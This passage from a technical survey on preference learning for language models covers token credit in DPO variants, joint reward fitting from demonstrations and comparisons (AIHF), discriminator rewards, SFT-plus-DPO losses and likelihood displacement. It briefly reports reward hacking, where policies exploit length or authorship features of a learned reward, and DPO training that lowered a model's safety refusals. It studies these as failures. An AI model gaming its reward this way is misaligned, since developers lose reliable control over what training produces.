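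Se-DPO's gains on Llama-3-8B are larger. With ArmoRM data, its answers were also longer than DPO's (an average length of 2,215 against 1,837), but it kept most of its advantage after correction for length (47.4 against 38.2). On MT-Bench, though, the score fell from 8.0 to 7.4 with PairRM data and from 8.2 to 6.9 with ArmoRM data. Zhao and colleagues trace the lower average in the PairRM run to mathematics (3.9), reasoning (4.5) and coding (4.6), while writing scored 9.6. A single wrong token ruins an answer most often in those three weaker subjects, so better token credit should have helped there first.

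To test whether token weights need updating, Zhao and colleagues froze them at the end of the 4% warm-up. With Llama-3-8B and ArmoRM data, the frozen version scored 41.2 on AlpacaEval 2, barely above DPO's 40.8. They conclude that credit has to evolve with the model. But this test froze the weights when they were least informative. TGDPO's weights are also fixed, but they come from a finished model, and TGDPO beat the frozen version in all four settings on both benchmarks. Weights from later in training may therefore work better whether or not they keep changing.

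Ji and Wan report the largest gains over DPO, from 62.8 to 73.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 51.2 to 64.1 on Arena-Hard. The share of responses that a safety classifier accepted rose from 76.2% to 86.8%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 58.3% to 67.5%. When they swapped the labels of 20% of the training pairs, TLRS-DPO lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO lost 8.7. They also report a drop of about 40% in average token risk, but the penalty directly reduces this risk, so the drop shows only that the penalty works as designed.

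Their ablation on a subset of GSM8K is harder to follow. DPO scored 72.4 and the full method scored 80.7. Under the published loss, removing the token scores should leave plain DPO, but the variant without them scored 75.1. Either that variant kept some penalty on the whole response, or 2.7 points of the full method's 8.3-point gain over DPO have another source.

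## How is a separate reward model fitted to both kinds of data?

All the token-credit methods so far compute the reward from the policy's probabilities. An *explicit reward model* is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The standard pipeline trains it on comparisons alone.

Earlier work on game-playing agents and robots combined the two kinds of data. Ibarz and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to imitate human players and fitted a reward network to people's judgements of short clips. In some runs they also created comparisons automatically by labelling a clip of human play as better than a clip of the agent's play. Their agents beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games. Bıyık and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, used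 demonstrations to narrow down which rewards a person might have in mind, then chose the comparisons expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

For language models, the main example is Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) present in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*. It comes from the same project as the shared rule of choice for demonstrators and annotators, and it uses that rule in training.

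### One reward for two datasets

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the reward network. In the notation used so far, AIHF solves

$$\max_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comp}}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the policy $\pi_\theta$ is itself the solution of a second problem:

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

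A reward model fits both kinds of data well if it predicts the annotators' choices and the best policy under it would plausibly have produced the demonstrations.

To train the reward network, one needs the gradient of the first term, which depends on $\theta$ through the policy. The lower problem has the familiar solution

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{R_\theta(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\theta(x).$$

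The reference doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its gradient is zero. For the last term, differentiating the sum over all responses gives

$$\nabla \log Z_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{y'} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{R_\theta(x,y')/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}\, \nabla R_\theta(x,y') = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla R_\theta(x,y')\big].$$

The intractable sum has become an average over the policy's own responses, which sampling can estimate. The two gradients are therefore

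$$\begin{aligned} \text{demonstrations:}\quad & \frac{1}{\beta}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{\text{dem}}\big[\nabla R_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla R_\theta(x,y')\big] \Big), \\ \text{comparisons:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{comp}}\Big[ \sigma(-m)\big(\nabla R_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla R_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \end{aligned}$$

with $m = R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_l)$. Both raise the reward of one response and lower that of another. In a comparison, an annotator has marked the response to lower. A demonstration comes without such a response, so a sample from the policy takes its place.

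Suppose all rewards start at zero in the example with two tokens, four responses, a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$. The policy gives each response a probability of 0.25, and the gradients on the four rewards are as follows.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of AA | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Demonstrations in the proportions 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | +0.35 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
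| One comparison in which AA beats BB | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first row has the same form as the SFT gradient on logits, but with whole responses in place of tokens. Each row sums to zero, so neither kind of data determines the absolute level of the reward. On average, a demonstration lowers the reward of every response the policy might write, in proportion to that response's probability, whereas a comparison does not change the rewards of AB and BA.

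The gradients also fade for different reasons. As in DPO, a comparison loses its influence once the reward model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. The demonstration gradient reaches zero when the policy's responses match the demonstrations on average, even though individual pairs of a demonstration and a policy response still push the reward up and down.

Training the reward model to prefer demonstrations to the policy's samples can lower the reward of good responses. Suppose a demonstration gives a correct account of the first Moon landing. If the policy's sample gives the year as 1959, the pair works like a well-chosen comparison, because it targets an error that the policy makes. But if the sample is a correct account in different words, or a better one, training lowers its reward just as much. The reward model learns to penalise the wrong year only to the extent that wrong years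 are more common in the samples than in the demonstrations. Comparisons can correct this, because an annotator can prefer a response that no demonstrator would have written.

The balance between the two datasets depends on $\beta$ as well as the weight $w$, because the demonstration gradient is multiplied by $1/\beta$. With $w = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the demonstration in the first row pushes the reward of AA with a strength of 7.5, while the comparison pushes it with a strength of 0.5. Changing the penalty for straying therefore also changes the balance, unless $w$ changes with it.

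### Alternating between reward and policy

The demonstration gradient requires samples from the best policy for the current reward. Finding this policy exactly after every reward update would take far too much computation, so AIHF alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward. It first holds the reward fixed and improves the policy for a limited number of steps with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO, a common choice for language models. It then samples responses to the demonstration prompts from the improved policy and uses them, along with the demonstrations and a batch of comparisons, to update the reward network with a step along the weighted sum of the demonstration and comparison gradients.

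The samples always come from a policy that lags behind the reward. AIHF's finite-time guarantee depends on keeping this lag small. If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the best one for it, and the gradient of the joint objective approaches zero over the rounds. The reward network therefore approaches a stationary point, where no small change to it improves the objective. If the reward had a separate entry for every response, the joint objective would be concave and a stationary point would be the best possible fit. With a neural network, a stationary point may not be the best fit, and PPO only approximates the policy update that the theory assumes.

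### Where the reward sits

AIHF's general formulation defines $R$ as a discounted sum of token rewards, but both gradients depend on those rewards only through $R$. If $R = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ without a discount, the demonstration gradient raises the reward of every token in the demonstration equally and lowers that of every token in the policy's sample equally. Adding demonstrations to the reward model's training data therefore still doesn't determine how reward is divided among tokens.

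A discount would remove some of that freedom, but there is no good reason to discount later tokens in text. With a factor of 0.99, a token at position 300 counts about a twentieth as much as a token at the start, so an error near the end of a long answer would hardly matter.

The variant of AIHF that trains the policy directly treats the whole response as a single action, so the question doesn't arise. In the experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward model also scores complete continuations. Li and colleagues don't specify the level for their smaller models. In practice, AIHF learns a sequence-level reward, and the reinforcement learning algorithm still has to assign credit to individual tokens.

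### What should a comparison measure?

The comparison term in AIHF can apply the Bradley-Terry model either to the reward, as above, or to the policy's probabilities. In the second version, annotators prefer $y_w$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x))$. This version follows the shared rule of choice exactly, so demonstrations and comparisons are both observations of the same policy.

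The second version makes odd predictions about annotators when the text is long. Suppose two equally good answers have 50 and 100 tokens, and the reference gives every token a probability of 0.5. The longer answer's log-probability is lower by $50 \ln 2 = 34.7$. If the two rewards are equal, the model predicts that annotators prefer the longer answer with a probability of only about $10^{-15}$. If real annotators are indifferent, the reward for the longer answer must be higher by $34.7\beta$ to cancel this effect, so the fitted reward model would appear to favor length. The Bradley-Terry model on $R$ does not include the reference's log-probability, so its reward doesn't have to compensate for it, but the symmetry between the two datasets is lost.

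### Multiplying evidence and averaging it

Li and colleagues explain the advantage of joint fitting with a much simpler problem, in which people choose from a fixed set of responses. The policy is the softmax of the rewards, with no reference model (or, equivalently, a uniform one) and $\beta = 1$ unless stated otherwise.

In the staged pipeline, the demonstrations give a reward estimate $R_D$, whose softmax is the SFT policy. The comparisons give a separate estimate $R_P$. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for $R_P$ with the SFT policy as the reference, which is

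$$\pi_{\text{staged}} \propto \exp(R_D)\,\exp(R_P/\beta), \qquad \text{the softmax of } R_D + R_P/\beta.$$

The two estimates add up, so the probabilities multiply. The joint method fits a single reward to both datasets. For two responses A and B, suppose that a fraction $d$ of $n_D$ demonstrators chose A and a fraction $p$ of $n_P$ annotators preferred it. If each person counts equally, the joint log-likelihood is

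$$(n_D d + n_P p) \log q + \big(n_D(1-d) + n_P(1-p)\big) \log(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the probability of A. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$q = \frac{n_D\, d + n_P\, p}{n_D + n_P},$$

which is the average of the two policies weighted by the amount of data. Some made-up datasets show how far the methods can diverge.

| Demonstrators choosing A | Annotators preferring A | Joint: probability of A | Staged: probability of A |
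|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 297 of 990 | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 5 of 5 | 38 of 95 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

In the first row, both groups favour A four to one. The staged pipeline multiplies the odds to get sixteen to one, as though the second group had a further reason to prefer A. In the second row, ten annotators outweigh 990 demonstrators because the staged formula includes the fitted rewards but not the sample sizes. The third row shows the problem of limited coverage. None of the five demonstrators chose B, so the SFT policy gives it zero probability, and no reward can raise that. A real language model never assigns exactly zero probability, but a response that is a million times less likely than another needs a reward lead of about $14\beta$ to become equally likely.

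The weighted average is exact only when there are two responses. Suppose there are three, each chosen by 30 of 90 demonstrators, and annotators compare every pair 30 times. A beats each of the others in 24 of 30 comparisons, and the others split evenly. The estimated probability of A is 0.33 from demonstrations alone and 0.67 from comparisons alone, so the average is 0.50. The staged pipeline gives 0.67. The joint fit gives 0.45, which is still between the two estimates but closer to the demonstrations, partly because the 30 comparisons that don't involve A provide no information about how good A is relative to the others.

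Adding a realistic reference model weakens the result further. The reference in language-model training is usually the SFT model, which has already been fitted to the demonstrations. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.8 in the first row of the table and the Bradley-Terry model is applied to $R$, a reward of zero fits the demonstrations, but fitting the comparisons still requires a positive reward for A. With equal weights, the two gradients cancel at a reward difference of about 0.84, which gives A a probability of 0.90. That probability is more than two thirds of the way from the average to the staged result. Joint fitting reduces the double counting, because the demonstration loss pulls the policy back once it overshoots, but doesn't eliminate it.

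The average is the right answer if the aim is to reproduce the distribution of human choices, but developers don't always want that. If A is the better response and people choose B by mistake one time in five, a policy that chooses A 94% of the time is more useful than one that chooses it 80% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a small $\beta$ sharpens the policy on purpose. With $\beta = 0.1$, the staged odds in the first row would be about four million to one. The staged pipeline gets the balance between the sources wrong. How far to sharpen the combined judgement is a separate decision, and a developer could fit the reward jointly and sharpen afterwards.

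### AIHF in practice

Li and colleagues trained Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations in which annotators marked the more helpful or less harmful reply. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on demonstrations from UltraChat and comparisons from UltraFeedback, two large collections of model-written conversations and answers, and tested the method on simulated robots. The conference version, *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reports large gains over existing methods, especially when the amounts of demonstration and comparison data are unbalanced.

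That is where the fixed-set analysis predicts the largest advantage, because only the joint fit takes account of how much data each source supplies.

AIHF also keeps updating the reward model on fresh responses from the policy. The usual pipeline trains the reward model once, and the policy then drifts toward responses unlike those annotators have judged. Li and colleagues list this mismatch among the faults of staged training. An improvement over a frozen reward model could therefore come from the fresh responses, from sharing one reward between two datasets, or from both. Setting $w$ to zero while still collecting new comparisons on the policy's responses would separate the two explanations, but it would require annotators during training.

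### A reward from demonstrations alone

The two-level problem still defines a reward without the comparison term. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) study this case in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, with a reward that scores the whole response and $\beta = 1$. An overlapping group, Li, Zeng, Wai and colleagues (2024), had argued in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* that the SFT stage benefits from learning a reward.

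For the reward step, Zeng and colleagues train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of using the exact gradient. They pair every demonstration with a response from the current policy and label the demonstration as the winner. Ibarz and colleagues used the same automatic comparisons in Atari games. When both responses in a pair have equal rewards, the gradient of this loss is half the exact gradient, so the two gradients point in the same direction at first.

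They do not stay aligned, however. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the best reward for these artificial comparisons is

$$R(x,y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{dem}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + \text{constant},$$

where $p_{\text{dem}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrators' responses. In the four-response example, the policy starts at the uniform reference. The fitted rewards are then $\ln 2.4$, $\ln 0.8$, $\ln 0.4$ and $\ln 0.4$, and the best policy for them reproduces the demonstrators' proportions of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In the next round, winners and losers come from the same distribution. The fitted reward is therefore the same for every response, and the best policy for it is the uniform reference again. Followed to the letter, with each step solved perfectly, the algorithm alternates forever between the demonstrators and the starting model.

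The exact gradient avoids this problem because it is zero when the policy matches the demonstrators, so the reward that achieved the match stays in place. With the artificial comparisons, small reward steps reduce the problem, as does starting each policy update from the previous policy instead of the original reference. In their dialogue experiments, Zeng and colleagues started from the previous policy and stopped after two rounds, long before perfect matching could become a problem.

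Their first experiment used Reddit posts with short summaries. The demonstrator, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, wrote 10,000 summaries for a 1-billion-parameter model to learn from. After SFT, the small model won 24% of comparisons with its demonstrator, as judged by GPT-4, and further rounds of reward learning and PPO raised this to 33%. The reward model also became more accurate on comparisons by human annotators, which it had never seen. Preference data still contributed indirectly, because the demonstrator had itself been trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, and its summaries carried those preferences to the smaller model.

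The second experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already undergone SFT, and used UltraChat conversations as demonstrations. The average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 60.0 to 62.8 over two rounds, and the MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, which uses similar pairs but no separate reward network, reached 6.16 on MT-Bench in its first round and fell to 3.29 in its second. A drop that large suggests an unstable run, so the second-round gap is weak evidence about how the two methods compare in general.

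Zeng and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs. A model is right about a pair if it gives the better response the higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| Reward model, round 1 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
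| Reward model, round 2 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

The reward model learned a good deal about whole responses from demonstrations in ordinary chat and reasoning, but its accuracy on safety fell to the level of guessing. A reward model trained to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own samples can only learn how the two differ. If both usually answer the question helpfully, the data doesn't show when a refusal would be better. Comparisons between refusals and harmful answers would show this, which is a practical reason to fit one reward model to both demonstrations and comparisons.

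### Quality or authorship?

A reward model that separates demonstrations from the policy's samples is a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates which of two sources a response came from. Its estimate need not depend on quality. If human demonstrators write short paragraphs and the policy writes bullet points, formatting alone may separate them almost perfectly.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, call this a form of reward hacking and suggest replacing the demonstrations with model responses. They first run SFT, then train the discriminator to separate the SFT model's responses from the initial model's. Both sets of responses come from closely related models, so superficial signs of authorship should matter less. Sun and van der Schaar use the resulting reward to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model.

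Their fix comes at a price. The ideal discriminator gives a response from the SFT model a probability of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}/(\pi_{\text{SFT}} + \pi_{\text{init}})$, and its log-odds are

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the sequence-level log-ratio reward of SFT, which anyone with both models can compute without training a discriminator. It resembles the reward in *Beyond Imitation*, but uses the initial model in place of a half-trained checkpoint. A separate network can therefore improve on the log-ratio only if its errors in approximating the log-ratio are helpful, for instance if they smooth over incidental wording that affects token probabilities but not quality.

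Sun and van der Schaar also relate the two uses of demonstrations to two divergences between the policy and the demonstrators. SFT minimises the divergence averaged over the demonstrators' responses, which heavily penalises a policy for missing anything they might write. Training against a discriminator can minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the policy's responses. This penalises a policy for writing things that demonstrators wouldn't, but lets it ignore some of what they would. In the example, a policy that always answers AA has an infinite SFT loss, because demonstrators sometimes write AB, but its divergence in the opposite direction is only $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$.

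### Eight features and a length shortcut

Limiting a discriminator's inputs is another way to stop it from relying on irrelevant signs. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, reduce each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, its length and the proportions of several topics. Their method, PARED, fits a logistic regression to separate demonstrations from policy samples using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. The reward is the logarithm of the estimated probability that a response is a demonstration. This reward applies to the whole response, and there is no natural way to divide a topic proportion or a helpfulness score among its tokens.

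Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments, which were 4,000 answers for adult or child readers. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained on them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared its answers with those of the original model. SFT alone won 79.0% of the decided comparisons. PARED won 72.1% without SFT and 85.8% after it. DPO after SFT, with demonstrations as winners and policy samples as losers, won 82.0%. The 95% intervals for PARED after SFT (83.0 to 88.2) and DPO after SFT (78.9 to 84.7) overlap slightly. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT alone won 57.9%, and PARED won 64.6% without SFT and 65.5% after it.

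Part of this reward comes from outside the demonstrations, since another language model, Gemma 3 27B, supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Wiliński and colleagues tested whether those scores were enough by maximising their average directly. On Qwen, doing this after SFT gave a win rate of 73.8%, lower than SFT alone, so the reward did learn something from the demonstrations about how to combine the features. But on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the direct approach had a win rate of 75.9%, compared with 61.8% for PARED.

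The small number of features made one failure easy to diagnose. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator before reinforcement learning and then kept it fixed. Its length coefficients were positive, so longer responses tended to score higher. During training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the discriminator scored a random demonstration higher than a random policy response only 7.6% of the time. The win rate after SFT was 58.1%.

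When Wiliński and colleagues refitted the discriminator on recent policy responses during training, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%. Without length among the features, the win rate was 83.7% with the fixed discriminator and 84.6% with the refitted one. Refitting mattered mainly because the reward contained a feature the policy could exploit. Nobody can list such features in advance for a network that reads the full text, so the case for refitting is stronger there.

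PARED also lessens the problem of vanishing rewards by giving half of the weight in each refit to the initial data and half to recent responses. In the four-response example, when the policy matches the demonstrators exactly, a discriminator that sees only recent responses gives every response a probability of 0.5. If half of the policy samples come from the uniform starting model instead, the probabilities are 0.59 for AA, 0.47 for AB and 0.36 for the other two, so the reward still ranks the responses correctly.

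It is less clear that the gains come from matching the demonstrators. When the Qwen model started without SFT, the distance between its features and those of the demonstrations fell by 69% during training. When it started from the SFT model, which led to the best win rate, the distance increased. A reward that is higher for certain features can keep improving answers even as they move away from the demonstrations, or it can push them towards a style that the judge rates highly. Wiliński and colleagues used a single language model as the judge and acknowledge that its bias towards certain styles or lengths may account for part of the gain.

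## What happens to token credit when both losses train one policy?

AIHF and PARED keep the reward in a separate model and need reinforcement learning to train the policy on it. A simpler option is to train the language model directly on the sum of an SFT loss and a DPO loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to do this with one extra setting in TRL, a library for training language models. The guide recommends the combination for reasoning tasks, where a model has to write good solutions as well as tell them from bad ones.

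Another option is to choose the loss pair by pair. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, report that pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in quality can destabilise training with a preference loss but still help under SFT. Their method, MixDPO, orders the pairs from easy to hard, applies a preference loss to the easy ones and switches to SFT for the hard ones. This makes sense at the token level because, when the rejected response is almost as good as the preferred one, most of the tokens that DPO pushes down are sound.

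### The weight on each token

For a demonstration $y_d$ and a comparison with margin $m$, the direct joint loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) - w \log \pi(y_d \mid x).$$

Li and colleagues call this Direct AIHF. They derive it by dropping AIHF's requirement that the policy be optimal for the reward. The requirement still holds, because the comparison term now uses the policy's own log-ratio reward, and every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio reward. With perfectly flexible networks, the two methods have the same solution, but Direct AIHF doesn't require sampling responses from the policy. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Direct AIHF beat a public model trained in stages, but full AIHF did better than both.

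In most joint training, the preferred response of each pair doubles as the demonstration. Write $c = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for the weight that DPO gives every token. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

$$(w + c) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t^w \mid s_t^w) \;-\; c \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(a_t^l \mid s_t^l).$$

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO loss into a positive and a negative part with one shared weight. Adding the SFT term makes the two parts' weights unequal. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the weights on the tokens' log-probabilities are as follows.

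| | $m = 0$ | $m = 2$ | $m = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, after the fork | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Rejected response, after the fork | −0.050 | −0.012 | −0.001 |
| Opening that both responses share | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The comparison loss's weight shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, but the SFT loss's weight stays the same. Training therefore starts as a mixture of the two and ends as imitation of the preferred responses, so the length of the run affects the balance as much as $w$ does.

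At the fork in the Moon-landing example, with the same token probabilities as before and $m = 0$, the comparison changes the logits of "1969", "July" and "1959" by +0.05, 0 and −0.05. The SFT term adds +0.02, −0.015 and −0.005. The logit of the harmless alternative "July", which the comparison left unchanged, therefore falls again.

The SFT term can also work against the annotators' preferences. In the dataset where contradictory figures occur 300 times in the rejected responses and 50 times in the preferred ones, the total weight on their log-probabilities is $50(w + c) - 300c$. This is positive once $w$ exceeds $5c$, which happens at $w = 0.05$ when the margins pass about 2.2. From then on, training pushes the model to produce contradictory figures about as often as the preferred responses do. Commas, which occurred 10,000 times on each side and so received no net weight from the comparisons,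 receive a weight of $10{,}000w$ from the SFT term. This can be useful for ordinary text because it protects words that appear in both good and bad responses.

### How a demonstration breaks a tie

Six out of seven annotators preferred AA to BB in the earlier two-token example, and two very different policies fitted that equally well. They give the four responses these probabilities:

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
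|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 (all credit on the first token) | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Policy 2 (all credit on the second token) | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.425 | 0.075 |

A demonstration of AB is about nine times as likely under Policy 1 as under Policy 2, so it is strong evidence that the first token deserves the credit. A demonstration of BA is six times as likely under Policy 2 as under Policy 1. If the demonstrations follow the proportions 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, only the policy that reproduces those proportions minimizes the joint loss. This holds for every positive $w$, because AA is six times as likely as BB in the demonstrations and the annotators' choices imply the same ratio.

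A demonstration of AA, however, hardly distinguishes the two policies (0.429 against 0.450), and AA is what a developer adds by reusing the preferred response. The joint loss still has a single best policy in that case. It never produces AB or BA, and it gives AA a probability of

$$\frac{6/7 + w}{1 + w},$$

which is 0.87 for $w = 0.1$. The tie is gone, but only because SFT treats every response that it never saw as a bad one. No annotator or demonstrator said anything about AB. Demonstrations from a separate source are more informative about token credit because they can cover responses that the comparisons leave out.

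### Why preferred responses can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two sums of log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that this is to be expected when DPO follows SFT on the preferred responses. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

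The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative once the policy differs from the reference. If SFT has made the reference reproduce the distribution of preferred responses, the average on the left is taken over preferred responses and must fall. In the summarisation experiment, the log-ratio rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell after an SFT stage, though the gap between them grew. Without that stage, the average showed little trend and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

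The log-probability can fall even as the policy improves. Suppose the reference gives the four responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and training with the original rewards and $\beta = 1$ raises AA, the best answer, from 0.6 to 0.86. The average log-probability of the reference's own responses then drops by 0.22. *AIPO* (2024) similarly reports a variant of DPO whose results improved while the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both decreased.

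The effect of this fall depends on which responses gain the lost probability, which the identity does not show. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall likelihood displacement and studied it in a very simple setting, using DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. Across three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probability of the preferred answer dropped by at least 0.21 in every case. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained probability, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

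If each token had its own logit, DPO would raise the preferred logit, lower the rejected one and leave the rest alone, so the preferred token couldn't become less likely. In a real network, a logit is the inner product of a hidden state, which depends on the text so far, and a vector specific to the token. Changing the hidden state therefore changes all the logits at once. In a simplified example, let the hidden state be a single number $h$ that multiplies how negative a token's meaning is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The model starts at $h = 0$ with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and can only favour "No" over "Never" more strongly by lowering $h$. At $h = -1$, "No" is nearly seven times as likely as "Never", up from 2.5 times, but the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.18 and that of "Yes" has risen to 0.79.

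Adding an SFT term on "No" to this model, with $\beta = 0.1$, gives the following end points.

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DPO alone, in the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $w = 0.05$ | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| $w = 0.125$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| $w = 1$ | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

No value of the SFT weight $w$ fixes a pair that the network barely distinguishes. A small weight limits the damage but leaves the wrong answer most likely. A weight large enough to restore the probability of "No" also raises that of "Never", so the comparison achieves nothing.

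For one pair in any network, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small training step raises the preferred response's probability exactly when

$$w > c \left( \frac{g_w \cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2} - 1 \right).$$

If the gradients are unrelated, the right-hand side is negative and no SFT is needed. The more the gradients overlap, the more SFT is needed. Razin and colleagues derive a related similarity measure, the CHES score, from the hidden states of the two responses, and find that it identifies the training pairs that contribute most to the displacement.

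The effect also appears in safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals over other responses to unsafe prompts reduced its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding an SFT term. That fits the caricature, since removing a pair removes its harmful push, whereas the SFT term only adds a push against it.

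### The SFT term as pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a different reason for the SFT term. Their concern is over-optimisation, since comparisons cover few responses and a fitted reward can be far too high for the others. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward, one that fits the comparisons while giving the policy as little as possible:

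$$\max_\pi \min_R \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - R(x,y_b)\big] - \eta\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}(R) \Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y_b$ from a baseline distribution that the data cover, such as the preferred responses. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. If the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped, the best policy for each $R$ is the familiar one, and its reward minus penalty averages $\beta \log Z(x)$. What remains is

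$$\min_R \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\beta \log Z(x) - R(x,y_b)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}(R) \Big\}.$$

By the log-ratio identity, the expression in square brackets is $-\beta \log \pi(y_b \mid x)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. The pessimistic objective is therefore DPO plus SFT on the baseline responses, with $w = \eta\beta$.

If the baseline responses come from the reference model, which Liu and colleagues allow, the SFT term equals $\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant. The same divergence measures the average fall in probabilities in the identity from *From r to Q*. The SFT term therefore penalises this fall directly but can't reverse it, because the divergence is never negative.

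Liu and colleagues also prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, even if the data cover only good responses. But this guarantee is weak when rewards vary widely, because the bound contains a factor of $(1 + e^R)^2$, where $R$ is now the range of the reward. With a range of 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound exceeds 50, even though no policy can fall short by more than 5. Swapping the maximum and the minimum also requires a convexity condition on the set of rewards, which a neural network may not satisfy.

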